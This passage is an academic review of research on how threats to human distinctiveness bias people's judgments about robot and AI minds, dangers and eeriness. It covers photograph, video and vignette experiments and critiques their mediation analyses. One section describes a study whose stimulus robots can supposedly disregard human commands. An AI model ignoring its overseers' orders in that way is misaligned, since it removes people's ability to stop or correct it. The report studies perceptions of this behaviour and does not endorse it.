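# How threats to human distinctiveness bias judgments about AI minds and risks

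## What distinctiveness threat is and when a judgment counts as biased

Distinctiveness threat is the sense that the boundary between one's own group and another is blurring. Social psychologists developed the idea to describe groups of people, and some have since applied it to humans and machines. They reason that people value being different from machines and may feel that difference shrinking when a robot looks like a person or a program writes like one. This reaction could influence beliefs that ought to rest on other grounds, such as whether an AI system is conscious, what it can do, and how dangerous it is.

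Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested whether a robot's appearance and claimed ability affect the belief that robots endanger human jobs and safety. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included a one-minute interview with a robot. Some viewers saw Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes that looks like its engineer. Others saw NAO, which has a head and limbs but is plainly a machine. Both had the same recorded voice. In some versions the robot and the narrator said that the new robots could outperform humans at things like tennis and chess, while in others they said only that the robots could do these things. Everyone then rated the threat from robots in general on a seven-point scale. Among people who heard the claim about outperforming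 humans, those who saw the android rated the threat to jobs, safety and resources at 4.88, and those who saw NAO rated it at 4.25. Without that claim, the ratings were 4.33 and 4.49, which is not a reliable difference.

Putting a different face on one robot for one minute shifted a belief about all robots by about half a standard deviation. Deciding whether this makes anyone's rating a mistake is harder than it looks.

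### Why groups want to be distinct

The usual explanation for such findings starts from social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner (1979) developed from a laboratory result in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*. Experimenters sorted people into two groups on a trivial pretext, or openly at random, and had each person divide money between anonymous members of the groups. Although nobody could give money to themselves, people favoured their own group, and they often cared more about getting it further ahead of the other group than about getting it the most money.

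Tajfel and Turner argued that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to. People want that part to be positive, so they try to compare their group favourably with others, which requires the group to be distinct in a good way. They compare it mainly with groups that are similar, nearby or conspicuous, and Tajfel and Turner expected the pressure to be distinct to grow as the other group becomes more comparable. They also expected high-status groups to feel this pressure once their position starts to look open to challenge, which is the part of the theory people have in mind when they apply it to humans and machines.

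One response to the pressure is social creativity, which means protecting the group's standing by changing which traits count. In Tajfel and Turner's example, groups of children competed to build huts. The children with worse materials could not win on huts, so they tended to build things around the hut and compare those instead.

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) tested the idea with photographs of robots in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*. They separate two processes. In reflective distinctiveness, members learn what defines their group by seeing how it differs from others, and the clearer the difference, the more they treat the groups differently. Distinctiveness threat belongs to the second process, reactive distinctiveness, in which another group becomes too similar and members respond by drawing a sharper distinction between the groups.

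The evidence for distinctiveness threat among human groups is weaker than its popularity in robot research suggests. *Intergroup distinctiveness and differentiation* (2004), a meta-analysis of 60 tests, reports no overall effect of distinctiveness on how strongly people differentiate the groups. In measures of behaviour, people differentiated more between similar groups, as the threat account predicts (the reactive pattern). In measures of judgment, they differentiated less between similar groups (the reflective pattern). This weakens the case for applying the account to AI, where the question is about judgments. Only people who identified strongly with their group reacted to similarity. The threat would therefore be expected mainly in people for whom being human is an important part of who they are, and a study that ignores how strongly participants identify as human could easily miss it.

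*Defining dimensions of distinctiveness* (1998) tested the prediction that groups differentiate most at a moderate distance, where they are similar enough to compare and different enough to count as two groups. If that carried over to machines, a perfect copy of a human would not provoke the strongest differentiation. *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations* (Rivera, Vu and Backstrom, 2024) describes an earlier review that found mixed results for the theory's claim that favouring one's group raises self-esteem. Extending the theory from human outgroups to machines is also an assumption, though a reasonable one.

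### Threats to identity and threats to jobs

People who don't care about human uniqueness may still dislike a humanlike robot because they expect it to take their job. Researchers therefore distinguish realistic threat, which concerns jobs, safety and resources, from identity threat, which concerns what it means to be human. Yogeeswaran and colleagues measured each with five statements. A typical realistic threat statement was about robots causing job losses, and a typical identity threat statement was that advances in robotics challenge the essence of being human.

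The two threats are harder to separate in the data than in their definitions. Their scores correlated at 0.65, so people who felt one threat tended to feel the other, and the android raised both. The identity scale is also broad. *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (2006), a review of research on human groups, lists distinctiveness threat separately from symbolic threat, which concerns a group's values. Yogeeswaran and colleagues define identity threat as covering values, uniqueness and distinctiveness together, so a high score may reflect distinctiveness threat but doesn't separate it from the others.

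### What people think machines lack

To say that a machine has come too close to being human, we need some idea of what people think the difference is. Much of the research relies on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Mind perception means attributing mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. In the study, visitors to a website compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about a single capacity or personal judgment, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more likely to feel pain than a chimpanzee. The researchers collected 2,399 surveys.

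The answers fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Respondents' ratings of consciousness also fell under this dimension. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and act, and includes self-control, memory and communication. Respondents rated Kismet as having a good deal of agency and almost no experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, place it between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old on agency, and about level with a dead person on experience.

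Ladak and colleagues also had 975 Americans rate newer systems on scales from 0 to 100. The 14 AI systems scored between 22 and 39 on agency and between 5 and 17 on experience, while an adult human scored above 90 on both. ChatGPT scored level with a rock on experience. Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score of the AI systems, about the same as a chicken's. This does not necessarily mean that agency ratings have fallen from the chimpanzee level found in 2007, because the earlier survey had people compare characters directly on seven agency capacities and the later one had them answer two questions about each entity.

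In the 2007 data, characters rated higher in agency were judged more deserving of punishment (a correlation of 0.82), and people were more reluctant to harm characters rated higher in experience (0.85). Someone who rates a machine's experience at zero has more or less decided that nobody can wrong it. The two-dimensional model is not the only one, though. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for only 8%, and Ladak and colleagues mention models with one, three and five dimensions.

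Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, drew the boundary differently, by asking what people deny to others when they treat them as less than human. He found two senses of humanness. Uniquely human traits, such as refinement, civility, morality and higher cognition, separate humans from animals. Human nature traits, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and drive, are those people see as typical of humans and deeply rooted in them, and they separate humans from machines. Across traits, ratings of the two were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as an example of a trait that is uniquely human but not part of human nature, curiosity as an example of the reverse, and imagination as an example of both.

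A machine can therefore reason very well without threatening what people think separates them from machines, because people mostly use reasoning to distinguish themselves from animals. Haslam also includes "individual agency" in human nature, but by this he means having a will of one's own. The rest of this report uses "agency" in Gray and colleagues' sense.

### Three tests for bias

Having a motive to believe something does not make the belief false. A translator who dreads losing work to software has a reason to rate its output as poor, but the output may well be poor. Someone who sells the software has a reason to rate it highly and could also be right. Showing that people feel threatened by AI therefore does not show that their judgments of it are wrong. That requires showing a flaw in the judgment itself, which can be done in three ways.

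**The judgment changes with something irrelevant to the question.** The robot interview is a fair example, at least for the questions about jobs. The voice was identical, and in a pilot study 85 people rated the two robots as about equally able at physical and mental tasks, yet viewers' ratings differed with the face. A convincing android could be evidence of how far robotics has come, though, which does bear on jobs, and the pilot doesn't rule this out. The face is plainly relevant to the identity questions, because looking human is one way a robot can blur the line between humans and machines. Irrelevance therefore has to be argued separately for each question. Even when the argument succeeds, it shows only that the two groups of viewers can't both be right about robots in general. The android may have made people too fearful, or NAO may have made them too relaxed.

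**The criteria change after a result is known.** Ferrari and colleagues cite a remark by the researcher Kaplan that once robots can play chess, people no longer think of it as a typically human skill. The remark is an illustration, not a measurement, and changing one's mind about chess can be sensible. If a machine wins by brute calculation, chess may never have required the abilities people thought it did. It is suspicious, though, when someone says beforehand that any win would count and then drops that criterion once the machine has won. To detect this, researchers need a record of the criterion from before the result.

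**Judgments are biased if they miss a known answer in a consistent direction.** Suppose a hundred people guess a program's exam score, which the examiners already know. Guesses scattered on both sides of the real score are ordinary error, whereas if nearly all of them are too low, that is bias. This is the strongest of the tests, but it can't be used for some of the questions people care about most, such as whether machines are conscious, because nobody knows the answer.

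A judgment can count as biased by any of these tests without distinctiveness threat being the cause. People may underestimate what AI can do because their information is a year old. Researchers may underrate a system because of anthropocentric bias, which means judging it by human standards without good reason, and this can happen without any feelings being involved. Attributing a bias to distinctiveness threat requires evidence that the threat caused it.

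### What a mediation analysis can show

Most researchers look for that evidence with a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one variable affects another through a third. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed some people robots that could supposedly disregard human commands and showed others robots that could only obey. The people who saw the autonomous robots felt more of both kinds of threat and had more negative attitudes to robots in general. A mediation analysis here would test whether the threat produced the attitudes.

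In an invented example, the autonomous video makes attitudes 0.5 points more negative overall and raises felt threat by 1 point. Among people who saw the same video, each extra point of threat goes with attitudes 0.4 points more negative. Multiplying 1 by 0.4 gives an indirect effect of 0.4, the part of the 0.5 that seems to come from the rise in threat. The other 0.1 is the direct effect. To check whether the indirect effect could be due to chance, researchers commonly draw thousands of new samples from their own data, repeat the calculation for each, and see whether the middle 95% of the results excludes zero.

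The 0.4 is the weakest part of the analysis because the researcher randomized which video people saw, not how threatened they felt. Someone who already distrusts technology will probably report more threat and worse attitudes whatever the video does. Or the video may first make people dislike robots, which then leads them to agree with any negative statement about robots, including those on the threat scale. The analysis can't detect this because the researcher assumes the causal order. Reversing the model to see which version fits better doesn't help either, because such comparisons can't identify the right model, as Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues (2022) explain in *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*. Measuring threat and attitudes before the video as well as after it would remove some of the confounding, as *Adjusting for Baseline Measurements of the Mediators and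 Outcome* recommends.

Złotowski and colleagues found that both realistic threat and identity threat mediated the effect, and that realistic threat was often the stronger mediator. This counts against identity threat as the main explanation, but the ranking deserves only modest trust because the two threats are hard to separate.

A better design manipulates the threat directly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, measured distinctiveness threat in one experiment and manipulated it in the next. However, *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that even experiments don't remove every source of error in inferences about mediators. Such an error could arise here, because a text telling people that machines are erasing human uniqueness may also make them worry about their jobs.

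## Humanlike robots judged as a danger to humanity

Engineers often give social robots, which are built to interact with people, a humanlike face and body because familiar features make them easier to deal with. Ferrari and colleagues suspected that this could backfire. An android that can pass for a person resembles an impostor, someone who claims to belong to a group without meeting its criteria. Earlier research had found that group members react harshly to impostors, partly because impostors blur the group's boundary. If people react to androids in the same way, the robots that look most human should also seem the most harmful to humans, even in a photograph.

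### The Italian photograph studies

In the first study, 182 Italians recruited by email and Facebook each saw pictures of one robot. Some saw a mechanical robot, such as a snake-like machine or a wheeled vehicle. Others saw a humanoid, which has a head and limbs but is obviously a machine, or an android, which copies the human body and has no visible mechanical parts.

They then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. The statements were that the robot "seems to lessen the value of human existence", that it "will soon control humans", that it could damage relations between people, and that someone could easily use it for evil. The average of the four ratings was the score for damage to humans and their identity.

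Average agreement that the robots would damage humanity was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The gap between mechanical robots and androids is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a couple of photographs. The gap between mechanical robots and humanoids could be due to chance (p = 0.08). All three averages are on the disagreeing side of the scale, so the typical person who saw an android still disagreed that it would damage humanity, but less firmly than the typical person who saw a mechanical robot.

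To find out why androids seemed more damaging, the researchers also asked how human the robot looked, with statements like "I could easily mistake the robot for a real person", how able it seemed to feel fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and how well it fitted 20 traits associated with human nature, such as being friendly or impulsive. Androids had the highest averages on all of these measures, but only looks accounted for the damage ratings. Each step from mechanical to humanoid to android raised perceived damage by 0.51 points. The indirect effect through looks was 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 1.2, and the type of robot made no reliable further difference once looks were in the model. Perceived feelings and human nature traits did not predict perceived damage once the researchers took the type of robot into account.

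Ferrari and colleagues conclude that the robots' appearance was responsible for the perceived danger and that the mind people attributed to them was not. The result for appearance was almost inevitable because they had chosen robots that differed in how human they look. Robot type alone explains nearly two-thirds of the variation in the appearance ratings, so adding those ratings to the model mostly repeats the information already given by robot type.

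The measure of mind has the opposite problem. Even androids averaged only 2.39 out of 7 for the capacity to feel, and a still photograph gives people little reason to rate it higher, so there was little variation that could explain the danger ratings. The researchers also measured agency, the capacity to plan and act, which is the part of a mind that bears most directly on danger. Androids scored higher on it than mechanical robots (3.17 against 2.50), but the researchers report no mediation test for it. The first study therefore suggests that a belief that androids can feel was not why people rated them as more damaging, but it leaves open whether a belief that androids can plan was the reason.

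The second study added a measure of distinctiveness threat. Its participants, 51 psychology students at the University of Trento (49 of them women), rated all three types of robot on both threat and damage. The threat score was the average of their responses to three statements, one of which was "This type of robot blurs the boundaries between human beings and machines". Mechanical robots scored 1.73 on threat and 2.78 on damage, humanoids scored 2.72 and 3.08, and androids scored 4.47 and 4.16.

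The researchers then added distinctiveness threat to the model to see how much of the difference in perceived damage remained. The F statistic, which compares the differences between robot types with the ordinary variation in people's answers, fell from 55.5 to 14.8, still far larger than chance would be likely to produce. By this analysis, distinctiveness threat accounts for part of the effect, and something else about the androids accounts for the rest.

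The students also filled in a questionnaire on how highly they regard humanity, and their answers made no difference to any of the results. This is only weak evidence against a theory in which the threat arises mainly in people who care about being human, because a sample of 51 could reveal only a large difference of this kind, and thinking well of humanity is not quite the same as identifying with it.

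### Three repetitions in the Netherlands

In *I, Robot*, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) repeated the second Italian study three times with students at Radboud University, using new photographs the third time. The table gives the damage ratings from all five studies.

| Sample | People | Robots each person rated | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, general adults | 182 | one | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
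| Italy, students | 51 | all types | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Netherlands, first study | 55 | all types | 2.02 | 2.56 | 4.12 |
| Netherlands, second study | 60 | all types | 1.97 | 2.60 | 4.03 |
| Netherlands, third study | 67 | all types | 2.11 | 2.60 | 4.57 |

Damage ratings always rise from mechanical to humanoid to android robots, and the increase from humanoid to android is always larger than the increase from mechanical to humanoid. I consider it settled that people like these participants give photographs of androids higher damage ratings than photographs of other robots.

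The absolute level of perceived danger to humanity is less stable. Ratings for androids were below the neutral point when people saw a single robot, but slightly above it when they saw all the types side by side. Seeing the types together encourages comparison, which may exaggerate the differences between them. The samples also differed, so the design may not fully explain the shift in ratings.

Because every student rated every type of robot, Müller and colleagues could run the mediation analysis within each person. For each student, they calculated how much more the androids seemed to blur the boundary than the mechanical robots did, and how much more damaging the androids seemed. If students who saw a larger difference in blurring also tended to see a larger difference in damage, the analysis attributes the difference in damage to the blurring. In the first study, the androids scored 2.10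 points above the mechanical robots on damage, and the indirect effect through distinctiveness threat was 2.11, which accounts for the whole difference. The 99% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.42, however, so the true share could be less than half. The indirect effect was 2.31 in the second study and 2.21 in the third, compared with total differences of 2.06 and 2.46.

Comparing each person's own scores removes one of the usual worries about mediation, because a general distrust of technology cancels out when the researchers subtract one score from another. A dislike of androids in particular would not cancel out. People who use the ends of a scale freely will also show bigger differences on every question than people who stay near the middle, even when the questions are unrelated.

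Müller and colleagues also tested whether attributing a mind to a robot blurs the boundary between humans and machines. Their students gave higher ratings than the Italians did, scoring androids at about 4 out of 7 for experience and about 4.5 for agency. In the second study, one of six mediation tests was significant: agency accounted for part of the difference in distinctiveness threat between humanoids and androids. The researchers concede that this result could be due to chance. In the third study, three of the six tests were significant, two for agency and one for experience, and all three again involved androids.

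They also correlated agency and experience with perceived damage, separately for each type of robot. All 12 correlations were positive, from 0.13 to 0.49, and seven were statistically significant, but which ones were significant varied between studies. Agency was significantly correlated with damage for mechanical robots in the second study but not the third, and for androids in the third but not the second. With about 60 people per study, correlations of this size will be significant in some studies and not in others, even if the underlying relationship is the same. The results therefore leave open whether perceived mind plays a role.

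### What the "damage" scale measures

Ferrari and colleagues took the four damage statements from a Japanese questionnaire about humanoid robots, where they are grouped under "Repulsion". The statements oddly mix ordinary danger, such as a robot that will soon control humans, with affronts to human identity, such as a robot that lessens the value of human existence. Agreeing that a robot lessens the value of human existence is not very different from agreeing that it blurs the line between humans and machines. When the supposed cause and effect overlap like this, a mediation analysis will find a link between them whether or not one produces the other.

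The statement about evil has a separate problem, because its full wording gives fooling people as an example. A machine that people can mistake for a person is better suited to fooling them than a snake robot is, so someone who rates the android higher on this item may be reasoning well rather than reacting to a threat to their identity. The item about control is a better candidate for bias, since a lifelike face doesn't by itself give a machine power over anyone.

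Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that the scale mixes different fears, but reply that the fears were highly correlated and that each item showed a similar pattern. This helps their case, because if the effect came only from worries about deception, the control item should not have followed the same pattern. However, a general dislike of androids would also raise scores on all four items.

None of these five studies manipulated distinctiveness threat. Müller and colleagues nevertheless describe the Italian work as having "causally demonstrated" that similarity undermines ideas of human uniqueness and so makes robots seem more dangerous. The photographs did cause the higher damage ratings, at least in the first Italian study, where different people saw different robots. But the evidence linking a blurred human-robot boundary to those ratings is correlational.

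Ferrari and colleagues suggest a change that could provide a better test, though they propose it as a way to make androids more acceptable. The android would have a visible mark, such as a tattoo or distinctive clothing, so that nobody could mistake it for a person. This would make the boundary between humans and machines clear again without changing the android's face. Because a mark would also make deception harder, either explanation could account for a lower score on the evil item. A lower score on the control item would be more informative.

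The samples are also narrow. Of the 233 students in the four side-by-side studies, 202 were women, and nearly all were between 17 and 24. In the first Italian study, which had equal numbers of men and women, women gave higher damage ratings than men (2.91 against 2.44), so the student averages may be too high. Nationality is less of a concern, because Ferrari and colleagues cite a study by Kamide and colleagues in which Japanese participants also saw androids as more of a threat than humanoids.

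People may react differently to a real android than to its picture. Ferrari and colleagues mention another study in which 24 people, most of them Austrian, met the android Geminoid HI-1 in person, and 45 of their 70 comments included something positive. That study had no comparison robot, so it doesn't contradict the studies that used photographs.

### Robots that outperform or disobey

The photograph studies gave people no information about what the robots could do. In the video experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, the android raised identity threat, like fears about jobs and safety, only when viewers also heard that robots could outperform humans. Among viewers who heard this claim, those who saw the android scored 4.56 on identity threat and those who saw the humanoid NAO scored 3.65. Among viewers who didn't hear it, the scores were 3.87 and 3.74, which is not a reliable difference.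 NAO viewers gave similar answers whether or not they heard the claim.

This seems to conflict with the photograph studies, where appearance alone had an effect. One likely reason is that those studies asked about the robot in the picture, while Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked about robots in general. A person can find one android sinister without changing their mind about robots in general. Yogeeswaran and colleagues' two robots also differed less in humanlikeness. Viewers in a pilot study rated the android 5.10 out of 7 and NAO 4.05, whereas people in the Italian pilot, answering a similar question, rated androids 6.51 and humanoids 3.76.

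Yogeeswaran and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the result. One is distinctiveness threat. People still have superior abilities to distinguish them from a robot that only looks human, and their appearance to distinguish them from one that only outperforms them, but an android that does both takes away both distinctions. The other is that films such as *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner* have taught audiences that capable androids fight humans, and the video may simply have reminded viewers of them. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. The android's effect on identity threat was about 0.6 standard deviations and its effect on fears about jobs and safety was about 0.5, so neither threat stands out as the driver.

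The same people also rated, from 1 to 10, their support for a US government robotics programme and for spending taxpayers' money on robotics research. Among those who heard that robots could outperform humans, support averaged 5.12 after the android and 5.85 after NAO. Among the others the pattern reversed, with averages of 5.94 after the android and 5.21 after NAO. Each difference is borderline on its own (p = 0.05 and 0.07), but the reversal is statistically significant. Lower support was linked more strongly to worry about jobs and safety (realistic threat, a correlation of -0.45) than to worry about human uniqueness (identity threat, -0.30).

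Złotowski and colleagues varied what the robots would do instead of how they looked. According to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), 176 Americans took part through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The robots that could supposedly disregard commands raised both realistic and identity threat, and made viewers more opposed to robotics research. But a machine that can ignore an order to stop is less safe than one that can't, so a sensible viewer would have more safety fears even without feeling any threat to human identity. Identity threat may well have risen too because people regard a will of one's own as human, but the video changed both how safe and how human the robots seemed. This may be why realistic threat was often the stronger mediator.

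### Which threat affects willingness to cooperate

In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Perceived Warmth and Competence of Artificial Intelligence*, Cui, Qiao and Liu (2026) sought to examine the two threats separately, asking whether either one changes the size or direction of people's responses to humanlike AI. They measured willingness to work with the AI as a teammate, which differs from a belief about danger because people can decline to work with a robot they consider harmless. They report that the six studies included 1,128 working adults.

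Two studies of 178 people each examined realistic threat. Participants imagined and described a robot partner. Half gave it a human name, facial expressions and a personality, and the other half gave it a name like XR-7 and a mechanical body. Participants in one study then read a news article that presented robots as little threat to jobs and safety, while those in the other read one that presented them as a serious threat. The articles worked: average realistic threat was 3.15 after the reassuring article and 4.24 after the alarming one. But the preference for humanlike partners barely changed. Willingness to cooperate was 5.70 for humanlike robots and 5.01 for mechanical ones after the reassuring article, and 5.69 and 5.10 after the alarming one.

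Cui and colleagues measured what they call uniqueness threat with the identity threat statements from Yogeeswaran and colleagues. Another 178 people saw pictures of robots that looked either very human or very unhuman. This time, willingness was slightly lower for the human-looking robots, at 4.70 against 5.10 (p = 0.052, or 0.039 after adjusting for gender). A human appearance lowered willingness by 0.83 points among people who scored high on uniqueness threat, but made almost no difference (0.07 points) among those who scored low.

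These results don't show that distinctiveness matters more than jobs and safety, because the two threats were tested in different designs. The researchers tested realistic threat with imagined robots, whose humanlike qualities were largely a pleasant personality, and uniqueness threat with pictures. Realistic threat might have mattered for the pictures too, but the researchers didn't test this. They also varied realistic threat with an article, but only measured uniqueness threat, after people had seen the robots and said whether they would work with them.

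One of the uniqueness statements is that lifelike robots are unsettling because they are almost indistinguishable from humans. Someone who has just shown little enthusiasm for working with a lifelike robot is likely to agree, so the result may partly come from measuring the same dislike twice. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to read about one threat or the other, then show everyone the same pictures.

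When Cui and colleagues reanalysed the picture study using people's own ratings of how far the robot had human characteristics, motives and mental states, the result reversed. The higher people rated the robot on these traits, the warmer and more competent they thought it was, and the more willing they were to work with it. The causation could run either way, since people who like a robot may also rate it as more human. The reversal does suggest that people respond differently to a human face and a human mind, and that a result about one should not be assumed to hold for the other.

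## Unease at machines that seem to feel

Robots can make people uncomfortable without seeming dangerous. In 1970 the Japanese robotics professor Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they look more human, but only up to a point. When a robot is almost convincing, its remaining flaws stand out and people find it creepy. They like it again only once it is practically indistinguishable from a healthy person. Mori called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. One of his examples was a prosthetic hand, which is most unsettling when someone shakes it thinking it is a living hand and then realises it isn't.

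Mori did not test the idea, but many others have. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) combined 72 studies and found an average effect of about one standard deviation, which is large. The shape of the dip is less certain. In a doctoral dissertation at Adam Mickiewicz University, Ratajczyk analysed 224,544 YouTube comments on videos of 33 robots. Words expressing eeriness became steadily more common as the robots' overall human likeness increased, and a valley appeared only when Ratajczyk looked at facial features alone.

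None of this explains why people find the robots creepy. The uncanny valley has a lot to do with beliefs about AI minds if the cause is a suspicion that the machine can feel, but little if the cause is an odd face.

### A computer that feels and a man who doesn't

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that a humanlike face leads people to attribute experience to a machine, which unnerves them because they expect machines to lack it. Agency should not have the same effect, because people are used to machines that act.

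In their first experiment, 120 people from subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second film of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, while others saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts visible. They then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Unease averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, though even the face caused little unease on average.

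People who saw the face also rated the robot as more capable of feeling pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30), but not of planning and self-control. Those who rated it as more capable of feeling were also more uneasy, and a mediation analysis attributed part of the face's effect on unease to these ratings. But showing the robot from the front instead of the back also adds eyes, artificial skin and an expression, any of which could be creepy on its own.

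The second experiment replaced the face with a written description. Forty-five people, with an average age of 19, read about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer". One version described it as a normal computer but much more powerful, another as able to plan ahead and act independently, and a third as able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Unease averaged 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel.

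This is the best evidence for the theory, because the researchers controlled whether the computer was described as having feelings, and it had no odd face that could have caused the unease. The description of feeling changed people's ratings of the computer's mind more than the description of planning did (by 3.5 points against 2.1), but that difference can't explain the result. If each point of agency were as unnerving as each point of experience, the planning computer would have scored about 2.5 on unease.

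However, the effect is suspiciously large. Each group had about 15 people, and the computer described as having feelings scored about two points above the others, more than four times the typical spread of answers within a group. Psychology experiments rarely produce differences this large unless the question more or less gives away the expected answer. A student who reads that a supercomputer feels hunger and fear, and is then asked whether this is creepy, can probably guess what answer the researchers expect.

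The third experiment tested whether a human who seems unable to feel is also unsettling. Forty-four people saw a picture of a man described as quite normal, as unable to plan or make goals, or as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. Unease averaged 1.88 for the normal man, 1.98 for the man who couldn't plan and 2.88 for the man who couldn't feel. Each description lowered ratings of the ability it denied by about the same amount, so this comparison is more even than the one between computers. Gray and Wegner compare the unfeeling man to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves normally but has no conscious experience. He also resembles a psychopath, however, and people may have thought that a man without fear or pain would be dangerous.

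A further survey makes the results harder to interpret. Twenty-eight people rated how well words for agency and experience describe typical humans and typical computers, and the gap between humans and computers was about as large for agency as for experience. If people expect computers to lack both, and violating that expectation causes unease, a computer that plans should also be unnerving, but it wasn't. Gray and Wegner respond that people have deeper expectations about experience that such ratings don't capture. That may be true, but the survey provides no independent evidence for it.

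### The same conversation with four different explanations

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) showed 92 people the same recorded virtual reality scene, in which two digital characters talk in a plaza, and varied only what viewers believed about the characters. According to ZME Science, the characters complain about the heat, the woman says she is frustrated by her lack of free time and by a friend who is late, and the man sympathises.

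Each viewer got one of four accounts of the same animated scene. The accounts described the characters as either human-controlled avatars or computer-controlled agents, and as either following a script or acting on their own. Viewers found the scene eeriest when they believed the characters were autonomous artificial intelligences. Ratings of how human and how attractive the characters looked did not differ reliably between the groups.

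The experiment shows that a belief about what controls a character can make it eerier, but it provides less evidence about which part of the belief matters. Stein and Ohler connect the result to distinctiveness, suggesting that people regard empathy and social understanding as especially human. But the eeriness could also come from surprise at an AI that spontaneously comforts someone, or from a sense that an AI acting on its own is harder to control. The experiment had only about 23 people per account, so the result also needs repeating.

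### Three explanations of eeriness

Gray and Wegner attribute the unease to a machine with feelings violating what people expect of machines, while Stein and Ohler attribute it to a machine with human abilities threatening the boundary between humans and machines. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2017), in *Categorization-based stranger avoidance does not explain the uncanny valley effect*, describe a third explanation, in which the unease comes from an error in perception that occurs before any belief about minds is involved. Some features of a face lead the brain to expect a real human and others an artificial one, and the resulting prediction error feels cold and eerie. A figure that mixes features of two animal species should cause the same feeling.

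The explanations make different predictions in some cases.

| Case | Violated expectations | Threatened distinctiveness | Mismatched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer described as feeling fear | Eerie | Eerie | Not eerie |
| A man described as unable to feel | Eerie | Unclear | Not eerie |
| The same animation attributed to an autonomous AI | Eerier | Eerier | No difference |
| An animal with mismatched features | Unclear | Not eerie | Eerie |
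| Androids, for people who see humans as very unlike robots | Eerier if their expectations are firmer | Eerier | No difference |

The first two explanations predict the same reaction to most machines, so results like Stein and Ohler's can't decide between them. The unfeeling man is a better test because his case doesn't make any machine seem more human. Someone could still argue that a person who resembles a machine also blurs the boundary between humans and machines.

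Wang and colleagues (2020) discuss a variant of the expectations account in which people stop attributing a mind to the android, rather than start attributing one. They first take the android for a person, then see it as less human as they notice that it is a machine. In line with this, Neuroscience News' *Why Human-Like Robots Elicit Uncanny Feelings* describes experiments in which androids looked animate at first and less so later. The case of the unfeeling man is as consistent with this variant as with the original account.

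Mismatched features, or something like them, must explain some of the unease. Gray and Wegner themselves mention evidence that monkeys react to almost-realistic monkey faces, which is hard to attribute to worries about human uniqueness. Ratajczyk describes the Thatcher effect. When someone turns the eyes and mouth in a photograph upside down, the face looks grotesque upright but fairly normal when the whole picture is inverted, even though inverting it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the person's mind. Ratajczyk's review also reports that disruptions to the arrangement of a face predicted eeriness better than difficulty in categorising it or a mismatch between its features, so MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's version of the mismatch explanation may not be right.

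The same feature can also support two explanations. *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, a commentary that favours mind perception, points out that altering the eyes can make a face unsettling. This could be because eyes are a cue to what someone feels, or because small errors in them are easy to see.

### Larger studies of attributed minds

If attributing minds to characters is an important cause of eeriness, telling people that a character has a mind should affect eeriness in larger studies too. Ratajczyk tested this with 116 people who played a conversational game with a character in virtual reality. The character looked like either a robot or a human, and participants believed that either a sentient AI or another user controlled it. Participants found the robot eerier than the human, but the kind of mind had no reliable effect on eeriness, either alone or in combination with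 appearance.

This conflicts with Stein and Ohler's result, but the study had only about 58 people on each side of the comparison, so it could have missed a modest effect. People also took part in the conversation instead of watching one, so they may have had less time to wonder what controlled the character.

The distinctiveness explanation doesn't fit the effect of appearance well. It implies that the human-looking AI should be the eeriest of the four characters, because it differs least from a person. Instead, the robotic look lowered ratings of human likeness, and lower human likeness went with more eeriness. In the photograph studies, by contrast, androids scored highest on perceived damage to humanity. Eeriness and perceived danger may therefore have different causes, and a study of one is poor evidence about the other. The robot in the game had an LED mouth and almost no facial expression,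 so people may have found it eerie because they couldn't read its emotions.

In two online experiments from Grundke's dissertation at the University of Würzburg, 559 and 396 people watched videos of a human harming a robot. Grundke predicted that the robot's mental abilities would affect how averse people were to it, but they didn't. The aversion came from the robot's apparent incompetence and failure. An injured robot is an unusual case, but these samples are roughly ten times the size of the one in Gray and Wegner's second experiment, where participants read about a supercomputer. Attributing feelings to a machine can probably make it seem eerie, but the effect is less dependable than that experiment suggests.

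### People who see humans as unlike robots

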